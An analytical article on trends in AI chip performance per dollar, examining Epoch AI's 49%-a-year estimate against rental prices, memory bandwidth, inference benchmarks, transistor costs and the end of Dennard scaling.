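For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the computing power of all the chips sold and divides it by what they cost:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The B200, a chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, reaches 2,250 TFLOP/s in the 16-bit format FP16. In the 4-bit format FP4, it reaches 9,000 TFLOP/s, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a guide from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Its TPP is 36,000 in either format, since 2,250 × 16 equals 9,000 × 4. A series that counted only operations per second would show a fourfold gain from the switch to FP4.

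The formula also requires sales and prices, which chip companies mostly do not disclose. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI splits the company's reported quarterly revenue between chip models, using management's comments to investors, and divides by an estimated price. The price covers the chip or its module, not the server. Epoch AI converts all spending to late-2025 dollars with the consumer price index. Without this adjustment, growth is 45% a year.

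### Flat, then a jump

Almost all the growth came in one burst. The averages below come from Epoch AI's quarterly table and are scaled so that an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1. The H100 is from the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
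| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly doubled each year after that. Purchases in 2024 averaged 23% more performance per dollar than those in 2023, and purchases in 2025 averaged 91% more than those in 2024. Growth had slowed by the last quarter of 2025, when performance per dollar rose only 2.5% from the previous quarter.

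### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look so cheap

The table also lets readers compare individual chips. The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell GPUs that NVIDIA sells with its CPUs, mostly in racks of 72 GPUs. Trainium2 is Amazon's AI chip, and the TPU v6e is Google's.

| Chip | Price Epoch AI estimates | TPP (H100 = 1) | Performance per dollar, Q4 2025 (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $26,000 in 2025 | 1 | 1.00 |
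| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | 3.8 | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 0.7 | 4.38 |
| TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | 0.9 | 5.88 |

Google's TPU is slower than an H100 but offers almost six times the performance per dollar. Most of that gap exists because the two prices measure different things. The H100's price includes profit for NVIDIA, which keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs. Google and Amazon design their own chips and mostly used them in their own data centers through 2025, so Epoch AI counts what they paid their manufacturing partners. Broadcom, which handles production of the TPU, makes perhaps 60% on each one. The TPU's price excludes Google's spending on design and what Google charges customers to rent one.

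Production costs allow a fairer comparison of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and a B200 about $6,400, so the TPU offers about 1.5 times as much TPP per dollar of production cost. At the prices in Epoch AI's series, the TPU offers 3.3 times as much TPP per dollar as the GB200, which uses essentially the same GPU as the B200.

A shift of spending toward in-house chips would therefore raise the average even if no chip improved. So far the effect is small, because the TPU v6e and Trainium2 together accounted for about 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025.

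### How sturdy is the 49%?

A least-squares line through the twelve quarterly averages reproduces Epoch AI's 49%, so it's possible to change one assumption at a time and refit.

| Version | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 49% | 1.7 |
| Only the five NVIDIA lines that Epoch AI lists separately | 48% | 1.8 |
| Without the H20, NVIDIA's slowed-down chip for China | 51% | 1.7 |
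| Blackwell prices at the top of Epoch AI's ranges | 44% | 1.9 |
| GB300 speed in FP16 instead of FP4 | 40% | 2.0 |
| Only the first eight quarters, to the end of 2024 | 19% | 4.0 |

The choice of chips makes little difference, but the GB300's number format makes more, and it shows a limit of TPP. The GB300 runs FP16 no faster than the GB200, at about 2,500 TFLOP/s, but it runs FP4 about 1.5 times as fast. Epoch AI's figures imply that it used the FP4 speed for the GB300. TPP stays the same when a chip halves the number of bits and doubles its speed, but it rises if the 4-bit speed more than doubles. A lab that trains in FP16 got less computing per dollar from a GB300 than from a GB200, because the GB300 cost more.

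Another weakness is the use of one price per chip. Only the H100's price changes over time, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and the same price is used for the H200, a version with more memory. These errors could overstate or understate growth. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said that the company had shipped the equivalent of three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. If the model's revenue figure is right, Blackwell chips were cheaper than it assumes and growth was faster. Epoch AI also revises its sales estimates, and in one update it raised its figure for the computing capacity of TPUs by 36%.

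Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The interval comes from bootstrap resampling and is too narrow if the resampling treated the quarters as independent. The six flat quarters followed by six steep ones in effect reflect one event, the change from Hopper to Blackwell, so they contain much less information about a trend than twelve separate measurements would. Fitting the same series at the end of 2024 would have given a doubling time of four years. If the next four quarters stayed at the level of late 2025, the growth rate would drop to 41% a year.

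Server prices extend the comparison back one more generation. The table uses list prices or analysts' estimates that Epoch AI collected, in nominal dollars. TPP per dollar is in TFLOP/s times bits per dollar.

| System | GPUs first shipped | Price per GPU | TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX A100, 8 GPUs | June 2020 | $25,000 | 0.20 |
| HGX H100, 8 GPUs | October 2022 | $34,000 | 0.47 |
| GB200 rack, 72 GPUs | late 2024 | $44,000–49,000 | 0.86 |

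The doubling time was about 1.9 years from the first system to the second and 2.4 years from the second to the third. Adjusting for inflation would shorten both. The GB200 rack contains much more networking than the older servers, which lowers its measured price-performance but may be worth the money to a buyer.

Over a longer span, Epoch AI finds that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the TPP. TPP per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, doubling every 1.8 years. This is close to the 1.7-year figure only because it includes an almost fourfold jump from the introduction of tensor cores in 2017. Without that jump, the doubling time is about 2.8 years. The series is good evidence of what buyers got between 2023 and 2025, but it gives little reason to expect that they will keep getting 49% more each year.

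### Rental prices

Many AI developers rent GPUs by the hour, so the rent matters more to them than the purchase price. H100 rents peaked near $8 an hour, according to Thunder Compute, a cloud provider. By October 2025, a one-year contract cost $1.70 per GPU-hour in the index that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The two figures probably describe different kinds of rental, but the direction matches Epoch AI's series, and rents fell far more steeply than the H100's purchase price.

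The one-year contract price then rose 38% in five months, to $2.35 an hour in March 2026, so a dollar rented 28% less computing. A year at that rate costs about $20,600, not far below the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives as the price of the chip. Most observers had expected Hopper rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation, and to higher memory prices. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped new installations, which tightened supply.

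Later in the year the increases spread to nearly every model. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on a November earnings call that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate. A customer paying double gets half as much computing per dollar as when the contract began. Rents for the B300, the upgraded Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60% since its introduction. In the year to late October, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

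Rental indexes disagree about price levels, though. Digital Citizen cited one index that had the B200 at just under $5 an hour in January 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported $2.31 from another index in early March and $4.95 six weeks later. Much of the spread comes from mixing long contracts with short-term offers. Most rental business runs on privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. Posted hourly prices change rarely and tend to lag behind the market, and in early 2026 customers often couldn't get a GPU at the posted price.

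Averages of posted prices can also change because the mix of chips changes. Sarı reports in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median for the newest group of chips (the B200, B300, RTX 5090 and AMD's MI300X) rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But the RTX 5090 and B300 didn't exist in October 2024 and the B200 had barely begun to ship, so the first figure must be mostly the price of the MI300X. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023, a more settled group, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

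Comparing chips on one company's price list avoids most of these problems. Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its prices on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Spheron's *CoreWeave GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) gives the list prices of CoreWeave, a larger rival. The last two columns give TPP per rental dollar, again with each seller's H100 set to 1.

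| Chip | Nebius, old price | Nebius, from October 2026 | CoreWeave, August 2026 | Value at Nebius (new price) | Value at CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | $6.16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | $8.60 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | n/a | 1.6 | n/a |
| GB200 | n/a | n/a | $10.50 | n/a | 1.5 |

A renter who moves from an H100 to a Blackwell chip gains 20% to 60% in peak computing per dollar, less than the 76% to 133% a buyer would gain at Epoch AI's purchase prices. At Nebius, the October price increase of 17% to 21% canceled most or all of the gain from switching to a B200. A customer who had been paying $3.85 for an H100 and moved to a B200 at the new price got only 3% more TPP per dollar.

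Rental prices therefore support the claim that a dollar bought more and more computing up to late 2025, but contradict it afterwards. Epoch AI's series doesn't show this reversal because it ends in December 2025 and tracks purchases. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives a growth rate of 49% a year.

### Chip prices in 2026

Purchase prices have risen too, mainly because of memory. Contract prices for conventional memory rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts projected a further 58% to 63% in the second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026). Together, those increases would triple prices in six months. Among individual products, the effect is clearest for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation card. Its list price rose from about $8,565 at launch in March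 2025 to $13,250 earlier in 2026 and $16,000 by August, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. It now offers 46% less computing per dollar than at launch.

For the large data-center chips, the price increase is smaller and comes later. In August, some of NVIDIA's biggest customers learned that AI servers shipping from early 2027 would in many cases cost over 15% more, according to *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. At growth of 49% a year, a 15% price rise cancels about four months of progress.

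Current prices for Blackwell systems vary widely. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites estimates of $30,000 to $50,000 for a B200 and $3 million to $6.5 million for a rack of 72 GB300s. A B300 system sells for about $600,000 outside China, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, or about $75,000 per GPU if it is the usual server with eight GPUs. In China, where export controls restrict supply, the same system reportedly cost 18.5 million yuan in October, more than four times as much.

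Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, is already on sale. The first production shipments brought NVIDIA nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and CoreWeave began offering the chips around the start of that month (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*). The only price estimate is secondhand. Akash Network, a cloud computing marketplace, cites Morgan Stanley estimates of $7.8 million for a Rubin rack and $3.99 million for a GB300 rack.

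NVIDIA gives two FP4 speeds for the Rubin rack, which Spheron lists as 3,600 PFLOP/s (thousands of TFLOP/s) for running models and 2,520 for training them. A GB300 rack reaches about 1,080. The Rubin rack costs almost twice as much, so its 3.3 times higher peak speed for running models raises performance per dollar by 70%, while its 2.3 times higher speed for training raises it by 19%. The GB300 came out about 16 months earlier, which makes the doubling time 1.7 years for running models and about 5 years for training.

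*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that in early tests with the language model DeepSeek R1, engineering samples delivered five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack. The faster of the two peak speeds would predict a gain of only about 2.2 times.

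## Does peak speed per dollar measure useful computing?

In the early Rubin tests, performance per dollar rose more than twice as much as peak speed predicted. Peak speed counts only arithmetic, but programs also have to move numbers between the arithmetic units and memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic in much AI work.

### Why a fast chip waits

A GPU's main memory sits in separate chips beside the processor. Its capacity is how many bytes it holds, and its bandwidth is how many bytes per second the processor can move in or out. SemiAnalysis lists the H100's capacity as 80 GB and its bandwidth as 3.35 TB (trillion bytes) per second.

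Take a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stored in one byte each. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads every parameter and does about one multiplication and one addition with it. The H100 reaches 1,980 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so the two jobs take:

reading = 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = 20.9 milliseconds

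arithmetic = 140 billion operations ÷ 1,980 trillion per second = 0.07 milliseconds

The arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. The model generates 48 tokens a second, and a chip with ten times the FLOP/s but the same memory would not raise that rate.

Engineers generalize this calculation as roofline analysis, which Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends for matching chips to programs:

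attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × operations per byte read)

With one user, the example model does two operations per byte read from memory, and the H100 needs about 590 to reach its peak. Serving many users at once raises this number, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. About 300 simultaneous conversations would keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

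Memory capacity usually prevents that. Each conversation needs its own cache of intermediate results so that the chip doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Blocks and Files' *SK Hynix proposes HBM and HBF hybrid for LLM inference* (2026) cites a paper from SK Hynix, a memory maker, which puts the cache for a 10-million-token conversation at 5.4 TB, or 540 KB per token. At that rate, the 10 GB left over on the H100 would hold about 18,500 tokens for all users together. The H200 has 141 GB of memory and could hold seven times as many, a difference that FLOP/s doesn't measure because both chips have the same arithmetic speed.

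Peak speed is a better guide when a chip processes many tokens together. Reading a 1,000-token prompt takes the example model 71 milliseconds of arithmetic, more than three times as long as loading the parameters. But writing the answer usually takes longer than reading the prompt, according to HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip*.

### Memory per dollar

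Del Sozzo and colleagues measured memory and speed for the same data-center GPUs. The last column extends each rate over the 18 years from 2007 to 2025.

| Per dollar of release price | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Rise over 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 40.8% | 2.0 | 470-fold |
| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 8.0 | 4.7-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9.2 | 3.9-fold |

Memory per dollar has improved more slowly than FP32 performance per dollar. Even the longest FP32 doubling time, AI Impacts' estimate of 5.1 years from street prices, is little more than half the doubling time for memory bandwidth. Adjusting for inflation of 2.5% a year would shorten the memory doubling times only to 6.3 years for capacity and 6.9 years for bandwidth. The data start in 2007, so they can't show whether memory per dollar improved faster before then.

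Memory bandwidth grew 22.6% a year, but prices rose 14.8% a year, offsetting most of the gain. In 2016 NVIDIA began to use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. The best bandwidth on its data-center GPUs rose from 333 to 732 GB per second, but GPUs with HBM also cost more, so bandwidth per dollar rose much less.

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth widened mostly before 2022. The P100 could do 26 FP16 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, and the H100 could do 296. The B200, which moves 8 TB per second, can do 281. In 2023, Epoch AI found the same imbalance across chips from several makers, with bandwidth doubling every 4.1 years and speed every 2.3 years.

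However, bandwidth per dollar understates progress for AI. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 lets a developer move four times as many through the same connection, about the same gain that 18 years of hardware improvement brought in bandwidth per dollar. This gain is hard to repeat, as are the gains in peak speed from smaller formats.

### The Inference Performance Index

Speed and memory trends differ so much that a buyer needs some way to combine the two measures. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed one for Epoch AI called the Inference Performance Index. It accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as FLOP/s. Inference means running a trained model.

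The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the method, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result therefore depends on how much cache fits in memory, how fast the chip can read it and exchange data with other chips, and which low-precision number formats it supports.

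On this workload, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit FLOP/s, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Epoch AI's price estimates imply that a GB300 costs about 1.63 times as much as an H100 did in 2025, which gives three quite different gains per dollar:

| Measure | GB300 relative to H100, per chip | Per dollar |
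|---|---|---|
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| TPP (speed × bits) | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Inference Performance Index | 25 | 15 |

NVIDIA claims an even larger improvement in IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026), with cost per token falling up to 35-fold from Hopper to the GB300. That is a best case, for jobs that need very quick replies.

The choice of workload explains much of the 25-fold gain. The Russian report gives the GB300 eight times the capacity of an H200, so the H200 must have about three times the capacity of an H100, despite having the same arithmetic speed. At SK Hynix's 540 KB per token, a 262,000-token cache takes 141 GB, far more than an H100 holds. Few people ran such a workload when the H100 came out, since language models in 2022 typically handled a few thousand tokens. The index shows how well each chip suits the work of 2026, not how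 much useful computing its buyers got. One workload also doesn't represent all agents. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth and to memory capacity vary substantially between uses.

The index also measures a chip's potential and doesn't account for how mature its software is. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 on Kimi K3, a large open-weight language model, actual throughput was about half the modeled figure. The comparison between generations still holds if the model overstates older chips' throughput by the same factor, but nobody has shown that it does.

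Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their total 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Because these are totals, they also reflect how much companies spent. Blackwell chips made up about 73% of inference capacity but only 50% of peak speed.

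Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. By its model, a Rubin GPU has about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300. Morgan Stanley's estimates suggest that the Rubin rack costs almost twice as much, in which case capacity per dollar rises only about 13%.

### Costs beyond the chip

The purchase price of a GPU also leaves out the server around it, the building, the cooling and the electricity. A rough five-year estimate of these costs for one GB300 uses the midpoint of Epoch AI's price range for the chip ($43,500) and the $3.99 million estimate for a rack of 72.

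The remaining inputs are assumptions. The estimate doubles the 1,100-watt rated power of the similar B300 to allow for the rest of the server, networking and cooling. Electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the chip runs at full power throughout. The building, with its power and cooling equipment, costs $12,000 per kilowatt and lasts 15 years, so a third of its cost falls within the five-year period.

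| Cost per GPU over five years | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | $43,500 | 61% |
| Rest of the rack, including CPUs and networking | $11,900 | 17% |
| Building, power supply and cooling | $8,800 | 12% |
| Electricity | $7,700 | 11% |

The GPU accounts for about 60% of the $71,900 total, which excludes staff, interest and the network between racks. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is a check on the construction costs. Epoch AI puts it at 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion, or about $32,000 per kilowatt including the chips. The assumptions above imply $37,000 per kilowatt, and a higher figure makes sense because Amazon's own chips are cheaper than NVIDIA's.

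Energy efficiency has improved faster than price-performance because rated power has risen much more slowly than price. The FLOP/s per watt of leading AI chips doubles every two years (Rahman 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it grew 55% a year among each year's fastest data-center GPUs, doubling every 1.6 years.

Counting electricity and buildings therefore speeds up the trend slightly. Suppose that 23% of costs depend on power, as in the table, and that computing per watt grows 40% a year while computing per dollar of hardware grows 30%. The cost of a given amount of computing then changes each year by a factor of

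0.77 ÷ 1.30 + 0.23 ÷ 1.40 = 0.757

which is growth of 32% a year, and the doubling time falls from 2.6 years to 2.5.

Even that small gain is uncertain. The H100 delivers 1.4 TFLOP/s per watt in FP16 and the B300 about 2.3, an improvement of under 20% a year. Servers and networking also reduce the gain, because they added about 13% to the price of an H100 but 27% to that of a GB300, if the estimates from different analysts are comparable. Some of the extra spending on networking is offset by higher capacity, though. In the index, a GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server of eight, even though both use the same generation of GPU.

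### Measured speed

Benchmarks time a whole job, so their results also depend on memory, network and software, and can differ greatly from peak speed. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. In this test, a GB300 rack supported about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, according to Forkast. Based on FP16 speed per watt, the gain would be about 1.6 times.

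Memory alone can greatly affect a GPU's output. In another test, reported by Nexithon Technologies, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a server with eight B300s. Adding fast shared storage for the cache raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, the GPUs spent 60% of their prompt processing on text they had already handled. WEKA sells such storage, so it had a reason to pick a workload that needs it.

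A benchmark result also depends on the load. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf tests, published results for a Rubin rack in November 2026. Serving 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32, and the first token could take nine seconds to appear. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens a second, but total output was 61 times lower. Goodput, which counts only the requests that finish within set time limits, is one way to choose between such figures.

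Software changes the results too. In the latest MLPerf training round, NVIDIA's results improved by 20% to 85% on unchanged hardware and AMD's by about 20%, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. An 85% gain equals almost two years of progress at the MIT group's rate for FP16 speed per dollar. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, found that the best-value chip also depends on the model and number format. On the model GLM-5.2, Google's TPU v7 produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in 8-bit formats, but NVIDIA's chips were cheaper in a 4-bit format, at some loss of accuracy.

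These changes make long series of test results rare. SemiAnalysis reruns its inference tests every night because new software makes old results obsolete, sometimes within days. MLPerf replaces its test models as AI changes, and a GPU from 2016 with 16 GB of memory can't hold many of the new ones. An old test small enough for that GPU would barely test a modern chip's memory or connections. Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak figures because no benchmark covers every GPU from 2007 to 2025.

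PassMark's graphics scores, which AI Impacts followed for several years, are a partial exception. Per dollar, they rose about as fast as peak FP32 speed. But PassMark tests graphics cards one at a time, so its scores don't measure performance on AI work that depends on large memories and many connected chips.

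## Why might the pace have fallen?

Peak speed per dollar rose more slowly on GPUs than computing per dollar had risen in the decades before them. Four quantities determine it, and each can speed up or slow down separately:

FLOP/s per dollar = (transistors ÷ production cost) × (operations per cycle ÷ transistors) × clock speed × (production cost ÷ price)

GPU price-performance, or speed divided by price, is the product of speed per transistor, transistors per dollar of production cost, and production cost divided by price. The last ratio equals 1 minus the seller's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors raised both transistors per dollar and clock speed. Since then, GPU designers have relied much more on getting more operations from each transistor.

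### The end of Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors once ran faster without making the chip hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974. Each new manufacturing generation cut the length and width of a transistor by about 30%, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

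power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Shrinking a transistor to 0.7 of its old length also cut its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) to 0.7 of its old value. Engineers could then lower the voltage to 0.7 of its old value and raise the clock speed by 43%. Power per transistor, which is proportional to capacitance, voltage squared and clock speed, fell to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of its old value. The transistor's area also fell to 0.49, so a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors that ran 43% faster, and give off no more heat.

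The voltage stopped falling this way in the mid-2000s. A transistor designed for a very low voltage never turns off completely, and the current that leaks through it wastes power. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink and the same rise in clock speed double the heat from each square millimeter. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat rises 43%.

The boost clock rose 5.5% a year from the GTX 1080 Ti of 2017 to the RTX 5090 of 2025. Most of the ninefold gain in FP32 speed between the two cards came from having six times as many cores. Makers also let chips draw more power. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the rated power of NVIDIA's fastest data-center GPU at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025.

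### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

While transistors shrank on schedule, the cost of each one fell 20% to 30% a year, according to TechInsights. The number of transistors a dollar bought therefore grew 25% to 43% a year, doubling every 1.9 to 3.1 years. That range includes Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years for GPU price-performance, so losing this source of progress would seriously slow improvement.

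Many people in the industry think the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm, a manufacturing generation that entered mass production around 2012. (These names once referred to a length on the chip but are now mostly labels.) Factories make chips on silicon wafers and charge by the wafer. EEJournal (2018) published figures from the market research firm IC Insights showing that revenue per wafer slightly more than doubled between 28 nm and 20 nm. Making transistors 30% shorter and narrower only doubles the number that fit on a wafer, so the customer's cost per transistor would not have fallen. Wafer prices had also doubled between 130 nm and 90 nm, but the cost per transistor still fell because the industry was moving to wafers with more than twice the area.

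Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, made the 28 nm claim in 2014. Milind Shah of Google presented supporting data at an engineering conference in 2023. Or-Bach reports Shah's finding as a flat cost per transistor since 28 nm, but Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that the cost of 100 million gates (small groups of transistors) had risen. Or-Bach had an interest in the result because his company promotes stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them. Google had less reason to exaggerate because it buys chips.

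A SemiWiki article written before 5 nm chips existed argued instead that costs were still falling in line with Moore's law. It cited Intel's projections down to 7 nm and the saving that the manufacturer GlobalFoundries expected from moving from 14 nm to 7 nm. GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, so nobody could check that saving, and Flamm found Intel's cost figures inconsistent from one year to another. The two sides may also disagree because Intel's numbers describe what it costs Intel to make a transistor, while IC Insights counted what manufacturers charge, including their profit.

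TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead* is also sometimes cited as evidence against the stall. In it, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips, argues that density is still improving and that designers can use the extra transistors for more cores. But density is the number of transistors per square millimeter, which can keep rising while transistors per dollar stay flat.

More recent prices suggest that logic transistors, which do the arithmetic, are still getting cheaper, but on-chip memory is not. Epoch AI estimates that a TSMC wafer costs about $17,500 at 5 nm and $20,000 at 3 nm, or 14% more. *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*, published by Bits&Chips, reports that logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense between those generations, while memory cells shrank by only 5% in the first version of 3 nm and were the same size as at 5 nm in the next. Ignoring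 differences in defects, a logic transistor became about 30% cheaper, while a memory cell in the later version became 14% more expensive. A chip with its area split evenly between logic and this memory would have become only about 8% cheaper.

Transistor costs look worse for the next generations. A 2 nm wafer would cost over 50% more than a 3 nm one, according to Design & Reuse, so density would have to rise by more than half to keep the cost of a transistor from increasing. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip will double, from about $5.40 at 5 nm to about $11 at A16, the generation after 2 nm. Bajarin's model is proprietary, and he is more confident of the direction than of the amounts. One cause is the rising cost of factories. A factory that can make 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion at 5 nm and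 $28 billion to $30 billion at the newest generations.

Inflation also affects these comparisons. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* notes that 4% annual inflation raises costs 8.2% over two years, so the cost per transistor rises even if density improves by 7%. In constant dollars, the same transistor would be about 7% cheaper. The evidence that costs stopped falling completely at 28 nm is therefore mixed, but none of it shows the old declines of 20% to 30% a year continuing into recent generations.

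### The limit on chip size

Designers can also speed up a chip by making it bigger. Lithography machines, which print the circuits onto the wafer, can expose only about 860 square millimeters at a time, and NVIDIA's largest chips had come close to that limit by the early 2020s.

Larger chips also tend to have more defects. NVIDIA builds in spare cores so that it can still sell a chip with a few faulty ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the chip inside the H100 has 18,432 CUDA cores, but the H100 models on sale use either 16,896 or 14,592 of them.

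For the Blackwell generation, NVIDIA got past the limit on chip size by joining two chips of about 800 square millimeters each with a fast connection. The B200 reaches 2,250 TFLOP/s in FP16, 2.3 times the H100's 990, but each of its two chips is only 14% faster than the H100's single chip. TSMC makes both GPUs on versions of its 5 nm process. Doubling the silicon makes a GPU faster, but it raises speed per dollar only if the second chip and the packaging are cheap compared with the rest.

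### The thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, explained in a 2023 talk how the company kept raising speed despite these limits. By NVIDIA's count, AI inference on a single GPU became about 1,000 times faster in ten years. The slides, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), start with the K20X of 2012 at 3.94 trillion operations per second and end with the H100 at 4,000 trillion. Multiplying Dally's four factors gives the total:

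| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from FP32 to 8-bit | 16 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Special instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | 37% |
| Manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 | 1.3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 | 10% |

Shorter number formats save so much chip area because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. An 8-bit multiplier can be about a sixteenth the size of a 32-bit one. Special instructions save energy because fetching an instruction and moving its inputs can take more energy than the calculation itself. A tensor core that does 64 multiply-adds for one instruction spreads that overhead over all of them.

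Manufacturing, which drove Moore's law, contributed only a 2.5-fold gain in a decade, or a doubling every 7.6 years. The other three factors all raise the number of useful operations per transistor. They explain why GPU progress held up after 2012, but designers can make each gain only once.

The thousandfold figure also leaves out price. If prices had risen 22.7% a year, the MIT group's figure for each year's fastest data-center GPU, they would have increased almost eightfold in ten years. Speed per dollar would then have risen only about 130-fold, doubling every 1.4 years instead of every year.

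### Huang's law

The rapid gains in GPU speed are known as Huang's law, after Jensen Huang. The law has no settled definition, and neither of the following versions includes price. Huang's original wording was a 25-fold improvement every five years, which Epoch AI converts to a doubling time of 1.08 years. Christopher Mims of the *Wall Street Journal*, who helped popularize the name in 2020, gave a much looser version, in which AI chips more than double in performance every two years, according to The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*.

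At a trade show in 2024, NVIDIA presented the steepest version of the trend, a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. It compared the P100, at 19 TFLOP/s in FP16, with the B200, at 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this is 138% growth a year, 65 percentage points above the fastest rate they found for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. They object that the series has only five GPUs and moves from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. Such a trend can't continue, because only two more halvings separate FP4 from a single bit, and 4-bit arithmetic already loses some accuracy.

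Removing the one-time gains step by step shows how much each one matters:

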